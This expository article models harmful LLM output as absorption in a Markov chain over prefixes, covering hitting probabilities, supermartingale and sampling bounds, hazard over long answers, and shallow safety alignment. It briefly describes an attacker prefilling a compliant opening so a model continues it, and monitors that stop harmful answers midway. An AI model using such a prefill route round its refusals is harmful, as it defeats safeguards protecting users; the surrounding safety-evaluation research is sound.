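# Modeling harmful text generation as absorption in a Markov chain

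## Text generation as a Markov chain on prefixes

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then uses those probabilities to choose the next token, usually with some randomness. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a special end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit.

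Because of that randomness, one prompt can lead to many different answers, and a model that refuses a dangerous request a hundred times may comply the next time. A natural safety question is therefore how likely the model is to produce harmful text from a given prompt. Mathematicians have long had tools for such questions in the theory of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present state. The relevant part is the theory of absorption, which deals with states that a chain never leaves once it enters them.

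Text generation is a Markov chain if the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt together with all the tokens generated so far. From the prefix s, the chain moves to the prefix "s followed by token v" with the probability that the model gives to v after s. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any model that generates each token from the ones before it is equivalent to a Markov chain on token sequences. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) set up the same chain in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* to measure harmful output.

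If the state is the whole prefix, text generation is exactly Markov, because the model computes the next token's probabilities from the prefix and each random draw is independent of earlier ones. The property would fail if the state were only the last token, since the word after "the" depends on what the sentence was about. Any process becomes Markov once its state includes its whole history, so this result is not specific to language models. Using prefixes as states also makes the chain enormous. Zekri and colleagues put the number of nonzero transition probabilities for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 10^9632, and it is finite only because the model reads a limited window of text. A growing answer never visits the same prefix twice, so transition probabilities can't be estimated by counting repeated visits within it. The description is useful only where someone can compute or bound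 something with it.

Treating generation as a Markov chain requires that the model's weights and the decoding rule stay fixed and that nothing enters the text from outside while the answer is being generated. The transition probabilities must be the ones the decoding rule uses. For example, if the rule always takes the most probable token, the chain has a single path and every probability in what follows is 0 or 1.

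### Harmful prefixes and the chance of reaching them

The harmful set is the set of prefixes that a judge labels harmful, where the judge is a rule, a classifier or a person. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and assumes nothing about how it works inside. Every probability below depends on the judge, so changing the judge can change the probabilities even if the model stays the same.

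The hitting time is the number of steps until the chain first enters the harmful set, and it is infinite if that never happens. The hitting probability is the chance that the hitting time falls within a stated horizon, or before generation ends. The chain also needs a state for finished answers. Nazeri and colleagues fill the places after the end-of-text token with an empty symbol so that all answers have the same length, which has the same effect as keeping a finished answer in an absorbing state. An answer that reaches the length limit also counts as finished.

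Write h(s) for the probability of ever entering the harmful set from the prefix s. Three rules determine it:

- h(s) = 1 if s is harmful;
- h(s) = 0 if s is finished and harmless;
- otherwise, h(s) is the average of h over the possible next prefixes, each weighted by its next-token probability.

The third rule holds because the chain must take another step, after which the remaining risk is h at the state it reaches. Suppose a model opens its answer with a refusal 95% of the time and a compliant phrase 5% of the time, and h is 0.002 after the refusal and 0.6 after the compliant phrase. Then h at the prompt is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.032. Nearly all of that risk comes from the compliant opening, which appears in only 5% of samples.

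Kapoor and colleagues give a simple procedure, called backward induction, for calculating the exact value. It builds the tree of all continuations up to the horizon, labels the leaves, and works back to the root. Its running time is proportional to the number of prefixes in the tree, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, the full tree has about 10^601 leaves. Practical methods therefore either explore a small part of the tree or look for bounds instead of the exact value.

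### The matrix formula

Textbooks on Markov chains write the same recursion with matrices. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between harmless, unfinished states, and let R hold the probabilities of moving from those states into the absorbing ones. A chain that enters an absorbing state at step k + 1 has first made k moves inside Q and then one move through R, so the chance of that is Q^k R. Summing over k gives

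(I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …) R = (I − Q)^-1 R,

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of the result belongs to a starting state and each column to an absorbing state. Cutting the sum off after n terms gives the chance of absorption within n steps.

In most textbook cases the sum is infinite, because the chain can return to earlier states. *Absorbing States and First Step Analysis*, a set of worked examples, includes a chain on six states numbered 0 to 5, absorbing at both ends. From state 3 it ends at 5 with probability 0.531 and at 0 with probability 0.469, after 17.5 steps on average, often revisiting the states in between many times. In a prefix tree, no prefix recurs because every step adds a token. With a horizon of L tokens, Q^L is therefore zero, and the inverse is the finite sum I + Q + … + Q^(L−1).

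For a given prompt, the hitting probability h is a sum over all harmless unfinished prefixes. Each term is the probability that generation reaches the prefix multiplied by the hazard there, which is the probability that the next token makes the text harmful. A model can therefore be risky because generation often reaches mildly dangerous prefixes or because it occasionally reaches very dangerous ones, and h alone does not distinguish the two cases.

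A much smaller chain shows the arithmetic. Let each step be a sentence instead of a token, and merge all texts into three groups: neutral, harmful and ended. From neutral text, the next sentence leaves the text neutral with probability 0.90, makes it harmful with probability 0.01, and ends the answer with probability 0.09. Here Q is the single number 0.90, and (1 − 0.90)^-1 is 10, the expected number of steps before the chain stops being neutral. The hitting probability is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Within five sentences it is

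(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) × 0.01 ≈ 0.041.

A hazard of 1% per sentence becomes a risk of 10% per answer, because an answer has on average ten chances to turn harmful. The risk depends on the ratio of the hazard to the rate at which answers end. If the chance of ending falls from 0.09 to 0.04 and the chance of staying neutral rises to 0.95, the hitting probability doubles to 0.2 with no change in the hazard. Merging all neutral texts into one state, known as lumping, is valid only if they all have the same chances of turning harmful, ending, or staying neutral, which is a strong assumption for real text.

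### "Has ever been harmful" and "is harmful now"

So far we have assumed that the chain cannot leave the harmful set once it enters. Whether this is right depends on what the label "harmful" means.

If the label means "this text has been harmful at some point", adding more text to a harmful text cannot change it. The harmful set is then closed under continuation, so absorption holds by definition. Nazeri and colleagues require every continuation of a harmful response to count as harmful too. They compare this to a robot hitting an obstacle, where nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the collision. Their forbidden-word judge satisfies the requirement automatically, since later tokens cannot delete a word.

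When a classifier or a human judges the whole text so far, a harmful label may not be permanent. For example, an answer may state a dangerous medical myth and explain in the next sentence that it is false. A judge could reasonably label the text harmful after the first sentence and harmless after the second. This move from text labelled harmful to text labelled harmless is called a return. Because such labels allow returns, the chain can leave harmful states, so they are not absorbing. How often models make returns is an empirical question.

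The two labels also give different probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues define their main quantity by the label of the text at the horizon, and in their experiments on semantic harm the judge reads only those final texts. This quantity is the probability that the text is harmful at the horizon, which is at most the probability that it is harmful at any point up to then. The two probabilities are equal if every continuation of a harmful text is also labeled harmful.

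Running an ordinary classifier on every prefix and recording whether it has ever fired turns it into a closed label. The state already contains the full history, so the chain doesn't have to change. But this requires one classifier call per token and creates more chances for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per prefix and independent errors, the classifier would fire at some point on 72% of harmless 128-token answers. Real errors are far from independent because neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so the increase in false alarms should be much smaller. Even so, a threshold tuned on finished answers is probably too low for this use.

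### Upper bounds from a function that does not rise

Nobody can compute h exactly for a realistic answer, so the practical aim is an upper bound that holds with certainty or with high probability. One way to get such a bound is to find a function that is at least as large as h at every prefix and easier to evaluate.

Suppose a candidate g satisfies three conditions: g is never negative; g is at least 1 on the harmful set; and at every harmless unfinished prefix, the average of g over the next tokens is at most g at that prefix. Then h(s) ≤ g(s) for every s, so g at the prompt is an upper bound on the hitting probability. The proof works backwards from the leaves of the tree. At each leaf, h is 0 or 1, and g is at least as large by the first two conditions. If g is at least h at every child of a prefix, then the average of h over the children is at most the average of g. The average of h equals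 h at the prefix, and the average of g is at most g at the prefix by the third condition, so h is at most g there too.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is at most its present value, and engineers who verify robots and control systems call functions like g supermartingale certificates. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that these certificates are appealing because they replace a question about a system's whole future with a condition on each step. In *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (2018), Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues proved that the bound is valid and that some certificate attains it exactly. The best certificate is h itself. In the three-group example, if g is 1 on harmful text, 0 on ended text and c on neutral text, the condition is 0.90c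 + 0.01 ≤ c, so c ≥ 0.1. The smallest certificate therefore sets c to 0.1, which is the true value of h on neutral text.

A perfect certificate exists, but knowing this does not help find it. Takisaka and colleagues searched automatically among functions with simple shapes. On one small test program, the search returned a bound of 0.505 when the true probability was about 0.116. On another program, the bound matched the true probability of 0.5.

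*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) uses a looser condition for finite horizons. The certificate function may rise on average by up to a fixed amount β per step, and in the simplest version the bound on the probability of harm within T steps is the starting value plus βT. The crudest certificate, which is 0 on every harmless prefix and 1 on every harmful one, meets this condition if the hazard never exceeds β. A slightly sharper form of the bound then gives 1 − (1 − β)^T. For five sentences at a hazard of 0.01, this is 0.049, compared with the exact probability of 0.041. The bound is higher because it ignores answers that end early.

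This crude certificate fails for token-by-token generation. If the model has written all but the last token of a forbidden phrase, the hazard at that prefix is close to 1, so β must also be close to 1 and the bound is useless. A useful g would have to be small at the prompt and rise with the probability of harm, so it would have to resemble h. The condition must also hold at every prefix the chain can reach, however improbable, because a single violation breaks the proof.

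Control engineers can often check such a condition because the state is a handful of numbers and the dynamics have a simple formula. Chen and colleagues, for instance, turn the search into an optimisation over polynomials. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, lacks this convenient structure. A certificate holds only for the model of the world that its builder assumed, and Giacobbe and colleagues study how to detect when a deployed system has drifted from that model. A language model answering on its own has an advantage over a robot here, because the network outputs the exact step probabilities. The obstacles to a proof are the number of prefixes over which the condition must hold and the need for a new check whenever the temperature setting changes, since that changes the chain.

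Researchers have tried learning the function from data. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to separate safe from unsafe internal states of the model, then uses the learned boundary to adjust those states during generation. Every position in an unsafe response is labelled "unsafe", even those before any unsafe content appears, so the training target resembles h in reflecting how the response turns out. Tran and colleagues report large reductions in unsafe output, but note that their guarantees depend on the learned function capturing the intended safety property. No finite set of labelled examples can establish that it does so at every prefix.

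### How the risk moves during an answer

The recursion for h implies that, at any harmless unfinished prefix, the average of h after the next token equals h now. Along a single answer, h is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The risk can jump up or down at each token, but it has no predictable drift. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines the same kind of function for a different final event, that the finished text obeys a given grammar. It relies on the general fact behind the martingale, the tower property, which states that averaging a probability over what one might learn next gives back the original probability.

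This martingale differs from the one in Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*. They add up the differences between the tokens that appeared and the probabilities that the model gave them, and prove that the total has mean zero even when the answer's length is random. That holds for any text the model samples, harmful or harmless, so the total carries no information about harm by itself. Their treatment of length also applies here. The end of an answer is a stopping time, because the text so far always shows whether the answer has ended, and the length limit bounds it. Under those conditions, a martingale has the same expected value at the end as at the start.

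This limits how high the risk is likely to climb. By Ville's maximal inequality, as Giacobbe and colleagues state it, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If h is 0.01 at the prompt, then h/0.01 starts at 1 and reaches 50 exactly when h reaches 0.5. The chance that h ever reaches 0.5 is therefore at most 1/50, or 2%. *SCARCE* (2026) contains a short proof. Applied to this case, it stops the answer the first time h reaches 0.5, or at the end if h never does. The expected value of h at that point is still 0.01. The answers that reach 0.5 contribute at least 0.5 times their probability to this expected value, so their probability is at most 0.01/0.5, which is the same 2%.

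The inequality holds over the entire answer, however long it is. If h could be computed, an alarm set to go off when h reaches 0.5 would do so in at most 2% of answers, and at least half of those alarms would precede or coincide with real harm. However, the alarm may give no early warning. In the three-group example, h stays at 0.1 while the text is neutral and then jumps straight to 1 or 0, so the alarm goes off only once the harm has arrived. The 2% limit also doesn't apply to a classifier's risk score unless someone shows that the score does not rise on average.

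### Upper bounds from sampling

The other way to get an upper bound is to sample answers, which requires no function on prefixes. We generate n answers independently from the same prompt with the same decoding rule, and the judge labels each one. The number of harmful answers follows a binomial distribution with unknown probability p, and Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn this count into an interval for p. If x answers are harmful and the error level is α, the upper end is the value of p at which x or fewer harmful answers would have probability α/2, and the lower end is the value at which x or more would have probability α/2. The interval contains the true p at least a fraction 1 − α of the time, for any n and any p.

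When x is zero, the upper end comes from setting the chance of seeing no harm in n answers, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients and no recorded side effects. Nazeri and colleagues keep α/2 in the zero case, which gives about 3.7/n. A thousand harmless answers bound the risk at 0.30% or 0.37%, depending on the convention. A bound below one in a million requires at least three million harmless answers in a row.

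The experiments of Nazeri and colleagues show how tightly a small token budget can bound the probability of a harmful answer. They generated 1,000 tokens per setting, with answers of up to 128 tokens, and no sample in their tables was harmful. For a prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the 95% upper bound was 0.264 in most settings, the value that a dozen harmless answers give. For a prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the upper bounds were between 0.038 and 0.052, which corresponds to about 70 to 95 answers, presumably because those answers were shorter. The lower bound was always zero. In a separate illustration at 99% confidence, raising the temperature (a decoding setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely) from 0.7 to 1.0 produced four harmful answers, and the interval jumped as they appeared.

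Sampling requires no knowledge of the model's internals and works regardless of the size of the prefix tree, so it is currently the more practical way to get an upper bound. For example, *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of unsafe output under one specified generation configuration. It measures risk as the probability a guardrail model assigns to the text being unsafe, so the bound covers only what that guardrail detects.

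A sampled bound applies only to the prompt, or the distribution of prompts, from which the answers came, and its stated confidence no longer holds if someone keeps sampling until the bound looks good. Testing many prompts also lowers the confidence that all the bounds hold. Among 100 prompts with separate 95% bounds, the expected number whose true risk exceeds the bound can be as high as five. To have all 100 bounds hold together with 95% confidence, one can set α to 0.0005 for each, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 7.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general formula over the rule of three because it allows any confidence level.

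*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply when a judge finds no harmful answers among n. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on the true risk is about 6/n instead of 3/n. If the judge reads only finished answers, the bound covers text that is harmful at the end, but may miss text that was harmful partway through. If the answers stopped at 128 tokens, the bound does not cover harm that would appear after that point.

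## What happens in very long generations

A bound from 128-token answers does not cover what would happen if the model kept writing. Markov chain theory gives an exact answer for a model that never stops, but that answer has almost no practical use. For answers of realistic length, the risk depends on how the hazard changes from token to token.

### Generation without an end

A model reads only a limited number of recent tokens, called its context window. Once the text is longer than the window, Zekri and colleagues take the last K tokens as the state, where K is the window's length. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are T^K such windows, and unlike a growing prefix, the same window can occur twice. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses the same construction for n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few.

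Zekri and colleagues proved that this chain has a single recurrent class, meaning one group of states to which it keeps returning. The chain passes through shorter texts only on its way to a full window. It also has a unique stationary distribution π, which gives the share of time that the chain spends at each window in the long run, whatever the prompt was. After n tokens, for n at least K, the probability of being at a particular window differs from its share under π by at most

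(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. Here ε is the smallest probability, over all pairs of full windows, of getting from the first to the second in exactly K steps. K steps are enough to replace every token in the window. Because the network's final operation gives every token a positive probability, ε is greater than zero. Decoding rules that set some token probabilities to zero break this assumption.

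If generation never stops, the model reaches every harmful window with probability one. In each block of K tokens, it writes a given harmful window with probability at least ε, wherever the block starts. The chance that it fails to do so in m blocks in a row is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. The same argument applies to harmless windows, so with probability one the model also leaves harmful text, and it keeps entering and leaving it forever.

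This is a version of the infinite monkey theorem, in which a monkey typing at random eventually produces any given text. A carefully trained model and a random typist both have a hitting probability of 1, so we can't use it to judge which is safer. They differ in the share of time they spend in harmful windows, given by π, and in how long they take to first reach one.

Once a harmful passage has dropped out of the context window, the state contains no record of it. Tracking whether the text has ever been harmful therefore requires adding a yes-or-no flag to the state. In endless generation, that flag eventually switches on with probability one and stays on.

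### Why the convergence bound is no use at real lengths

From any full window, the probabilities of all possible windows K steps later add up to 1. There are T^K such windows, so the smallest probability, and therefore ε, is at most T^-K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, roughly the sizes used in GPT-3, the largest possible ε is about 10^-9624. Even at that value, the convergence bound does not fall to one half until the model has generated more than 10^9626 tokens.

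The bound is far too loose to show whether a real language model forgets its prompt quickly or slowly. A model that picks every token uniformly at random reaches its stationary distribution exactly after 2,048 tokens, when its whole window is random. For this model ε equals T^-K, so the bound still exceeds 10^9626 tokens. In a plot comparing their small example with three large models, Zekri and colleagues set ε to 10^-6, which is thousands of orders of magnitude above the largest value possible for a window of 2,048 tokens.

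The small example is more informative because its transition matrix is small enough to compute in full. It uses a tiny GPT-like model trained on a sequence of 40 binary digits in which the parity of the previous three digits determines the next one. With two tokens and a window of three, the chain has only 14 states. At temperature 1 it took about 300 steps to reach its stationary distribution, and at temperature 2 about 30. At temperature 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps.

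A model that followed the training rule perfectly would repeat the same few windows forever, so this chain can mix only by producing digits that break the rule. With two tokens, temperature τ raises the odds of the less likely one to the power 1/τ. If the odds of a rule-breaking digit are 1 to 300 at temperature 1, they are about 1 to 17 at temperature 2 and 1 to 2 trillion at temperature 0.2. This rough calculation fits the measured times reasonably well. At a low temperature, a chain can therefore stay in one region for longer than anyone would run it, even though the theorem guarantees that it eventually leaves.

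### Answers that end

The result about endless generation treats the end-of-text token as an ordinary token, but in real use the answer stops there, which makes the end of text an absorbing state. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) notes that a chain with an absorbing state is never irreducible, meaning it can't get from every state to every other. An answer that has ended without harm will never reach a harmful window, so the hitting probability no longer has to be 1.

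If the chance of stopping is at least c at every token, the average answer has at most 1/c tokens. As in the three-group example, the hitting probability then depends on the hazard relative to the chance of stopping.

### The argument that errors must accumulate

A better-known argument about long answers applies at any finite length. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has made it in many talks. In the slides of *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), e is the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that models of this kind "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." without a major redesign. Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still regards the approach as essentially a dead end.

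For harm, e is the hazard, the chance per token of entering the harmful state. The probability of having entered it within n tokens is 1 − (1 − e)^n. At a hazard of 0.0001, this is 9.5% after 1,000 tokens and 63% after 10,000, so a hazard too small to notice in short answers would make most very long ones harmful.

LeCun acknowledges that the formula assumes errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The assumption also appears next to the formula in the slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, separates three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can't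 recover from them.

For the first entry into the harmful set, independence matters less than this list suggests. Let h_t be the hazard at token t, averaged over the answers that are still harmless and unfinished just before it. If we ignore stopping for the moment, the probability of no harm through token n is exactly

(1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n),

however strongly the tokens depend on one another, because each factor is already conditional on what came before. The assumption that matters is that h_t stays constant, or at least does not shrink towards zero. If the sum of all the hazards is infinite, the hitting probability tends to 1. If the sum is finite and no single hazard equals 1, the hitting probability stays below 1, and it can never exceed the sum.

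Suppose the hazard at token t is 0.005 × 0.9^(t−1). The hazard at the first token is fifty times that in the constant example, but the hazards add up to only 0.05, so the hitting probability stays below 5% at any length. A hazard of 0.005/t is an intermediate case, because the running total grows without limit but extremely slowly.

| Hazard at token t | Within 100 tokens | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 | Without limit |
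|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.005/t | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 100% |
| 0.005 × 0.9^(t−1) | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

In the second row, the hitting probability tends to 1 but reaches one half only after about 10^60 tokens. For any answer short enough for someone to read, the second and third rows are practically the same.

The shape of the hazard also affects what we can infer about long answers from a test on short ones. Suppose sampling has shown that the risk within 128 tokens is at most 3.8%, about the size of the bounds that Nazeri and colleagues obtained for one small model. If the hazard is constant, the risk within 10,000 tokens could be as high as 95%. If nearly all the hazard falls in the first 128 tokens, the risk within 10,000 is still at most about 3.8%, and the short test alone cannot distinguish this case from the first.

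### Recovery and concentration

Replies to LeCun make two main arguments, only one of which applies fully to harmful text. The first is that models correct their own mistakes. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of error can therefore fall as the text gets longer, whereas under (1 − e)^n it can only rise. Miranda proposes testing this idea by fitting a two-state chain with a positive chance of recovery at each step and checking whether it predicts success at different lengths better than (1 − e)^n does.

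Suppose harmless text turns harmful with probability 0.0001 per token, and harmful text turns harmless again with probability 0.01. In the long run, the text is harmful about 1% of the time, since 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0099. But the chance that it has been harmful at some point within 10,000 tokens is still 63%, because recovery can only happen after the text has first turned harmful. Recovery helps when only the final answer counts, as in arithmetic, but a correction may come too late if a reader has already seen dangerous instructions.

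*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) emphasises the opposite possibility, that an early mistake the model cannot undo spreads through the rest of its reasoning. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If each step fails at rate q when all earlier steps are correct, and earlier failures raise later rates by a factor c, the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). The paper offers the formula as a qualitative approximation and does not fit q or c to data.

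The growth in that formula comes entirely from texts that have already gone wrong. Before the first failure the rate is q, so this mechanism doesn't change when a text first becomes harmful. It would do so only if milder problems, which the judge still labels harmless, made harmful text more likely later, which is plausible. Someone in the forum discussion argued that a model's own output takes it steadily further from the human text it was trained on, and that nothing in its training shows it how to behave there. The post's author replied that long sequences from almost any two different sources drift apart in probability, and that this drift need not make the text less sensible.

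The second route is to argue that a few tokens carry most of the risk. This would help with harm as well, because it changes the hazards themselves. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, and the remaining n − k, which nearby words largely determine. The probability of a correct answer is then roughly

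(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

with a high error rate for key tokens and a very low one for the rest. The studies they cite put key tokens at 5% to 10% of text. If the number of key tokens grows like the logarithm of the length, and errors on the other tokens are negligible, the success probability falls as a power of n. If it grows like the square root, the decline is faster but still slower than exponential, and if it stops growing, so does the risk.

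All three cases require key tokens to become a smaller fraction of the text as it gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements of this fraction, but if it stays constant, the probability of an error-free answer still decays exponentially with length. For example, if 9% of tokens are key and each key token has an error rate of 0.001, a 10,000-token answer contains 900 key tokens and fails with probability 59%, even if the other tokens are perfect. Arbuzov and colleagues describe slower growth in the number of key tokens as a hypothesis, and say that no one has yet measured that number and both error rates together on one benchmark.

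*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) continues this line of work, arguing that serious failures within a limited area of use fall into a modest number of recurring types. It also re-examines the results most often cited as evidence of steep decline and finds that accuracy depends more on features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, than on the number of tokens. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes errors to imprecise attention when a task involves many similar tokens, and its formula matched the observed error rates in several cases. If harm behaves the same way, a long answer to a harmless request need not be especially risky, but none of this work measures harm.

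### Where outcomes change

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring a hazard curve. The researchers took one answer from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for each of 30 questions in seven tasks. At each token they considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. A token counted as a fork if choosing it changed the distribution of final answers by more than a set threshold. The hazard at a position was the total probability of the forks there. The method required generating about a million tokens for each answer studied.

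In the plotted examples, the hazard was low at most tokens and spiked sharply at a few. In a question about an actress, the correct name remained the most likely final answer until token 34, where the model wrote a wrong name and the distribution collapsed onto it. In a mathematics problem, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. But the small hazards also added up. The average probability of reaching the end without a fork ranged from 13% on a set of general-knowledge questions to 33% on one of the mathematics sets. The paper's printed formula for this probability multiplies the hazards themselves, which can't produce the falling curves it shows, while the usual product of one minus each hazard would.

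Bigelow and colleagues also looked for lasting shifts in the distribution of final answers. The position of these shifts varied by task, so no single curve of hazard against position would fit all seven tasks. In a task about joining the last letters of names, shifts were most common early in the answer. In three tasks involving mathematics or chains of facts, most came in the middle, and three tasks had many close to the end. The share of answers with at least one clear shift ranged from zero in a coin-flipping task to 63% in the last-letter task.

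These forks are changes of answer in either direction, so a low survival figure does not mean the model is usually wrong. The 5% cutoff is a more serious problem for applying the method to harm. The analysis would miss a harmful continuation that begins with a token of probability 0.1%, yet an answer with ten positions where such a token could be sampled would carry a risk of about 1%.

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a theory of why outcomes settle so abruptly. It treats a model's output as a mixture of types, such as safe and unsafe answers, and asks how much of a finished answer one can delete and regenerate before its type might change. The narrow range of positions over which this happens is called a critical window. In one example, a random walk steps upwards with probability 0.5 + Δ if it is of the successful type and 0.5 − Δ otherwise. About 1/Δ² steps are enough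 to tell the types apart, or on the order of a hundred when Δ = 0.1, however long the walk continues.

Li and colleagues assume that safe and harmful answers diverge within the first few tokens, because safe answers open with a refusal. This agrees with evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first tokens. Their own experiments with three open models covered mathematics and reasoning, where critical windows often coincided with mistakes. They also show that the number of successive windows, even if each is narrow, can grow in proportion to the length of the text. An answer that keeps moving to new subjects may therefore have a new chance of turning harmful each time, and its total hazard need not be finite.

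A mixture can also make the hazard appear to fall when no answer is becoming safer. Suppose 5% of answers take a dangerous course with a constant hazard of 0.02 per token, and the other 95% have no hazard. The average hazard starts at 0.001. By token 200, nearly all the dangerous answers have turned harmful and dropped out of the count, and the average among those left is below 0.00002. The hitting probability can't exceed 5%, however long the answers are, but a dangerous answer that hasn't yet turned harmful still has a 0.02 chance of doing so at the next token.

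One could measure the hazard of harm by position by running a judge on every prefix, counting the answers it first flags at each position, and dividing by the number still harmless and unfinished at that point. At a hazard of 0.0001, ten thousand harmless, unfinished answers would produce about one event per token. Pooling a hundred neighbouring positions would give about 100 events, enough to estimate their average hazard to within roughly 20%. This is feasible for a small model, despite the compute needed to judge every prefix.

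Existing labels for individual tokens are a poor substitute. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which develops a monitor that can stop harmful answers midway, compared three ways of labeling tokens. The first looked for tokens whose probabilities differed sharply between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. The second used a strong model to choose which tokens to delete to make the text harmless. The third, which performed best, marked the content words in responses already known to be harmful, but not function words such as "the" and "of". A hazard curve built on those labels would mostly show where the first content word falls.

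### Repetition loops

Earlier language models would sometimes repeat a phrase again and again, and such a loop is one kind of region that text rarely leaves. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) analysed these loops with a Markov chain in which the state is only the last word and the end-of-sentence symbol is absorbing. They traced the loops to "high inflow" words, which are very likely to follow many other words, so text that leaves one easily returns to it. Merging these words with the words that lead to them reduced repetition in their experiments on translation and language modelling.

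Repetition is worst when the model always chooses the most probable word, because each word then has only one successor. The same reasoning applies to the full context window of a modern model. If the model always takes the most probable token and never ends the answer, it must eventually return to a window it has already visited, because there are finitely many, and it then repeats itself forever. Random sampling makes it possible to escape the loop, but this can take a long time. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the loop, the loop lasts a million tokens on average. Fu and colleagues found that a higher chance of ending the sentence lowers their upper bound on repetition. Their extension to real models assumes that the last word mostly determines the next one and that the rest of the text adds only small random changes, which is doubtful for a model that uses thousands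 of tokens of context.

When a model gets stuck in a harmless loop, the hazard can fall almost to zero because the model writes nothing new. Very long samples full of repetition would therefore make the model look safer per token than it is in ordinary text. A model stuck in a harmful loop keeps producing harmful text, so the harmful state behaves in practice as if it were absorbing, even when the chain is theoretically guaranteed to leave it.

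## Treating refusal as an absorbing state

Refusal is also an absorbing state if a model that has started to refuse never goes on to comply. Every answer that reaches this state then stays safe. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* to study how far into an answer safety training should reach.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Such a model opens with a refusal when asked for something dangerous, but if an attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer, the model tends to continue it. To fix this, they added training examples in which the refusal comes later, at a random position. Kao and colleagues wanted to calculate the best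 position instead.

The paper first appeared as a preprint. The NeurIPS 2025 version, retitled *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports results on six language models in its abstract, where the preprint has three. It also presents using several models together as a case for spending more computation on safety while a model is running. Both versions claim the first theoretical result on finding the best depth. The preprint builds that result from a hitting formula, an assumption about refusal and a theorem about fine-tuning.

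### The formula and the assumption

Kao and colleagues start from the standard matrix formula for absorption. They limit Q to the harmless states from which the chain can still reach harm, so that the inverse exists, and write the hitting probability as

p₀ᵀ (I − Q)^-1 Q_harm 1,

where p₀ is the distribution over starting states, Q_harm holds the probabilities of moving into harmful states, and the final 1 is a column of ones that adds those states up.

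They call a model safely aligned if this probability is at most ε for every starting distribution or, equivalently, for the worst starting state. That is too strict for a chain of prefixes, because even a very careful model may be almost certain to complete a harmful phrase that lacks only its last token. The preprint also gives a more sensible definition, which uses the worst prompt instead of the worst state.

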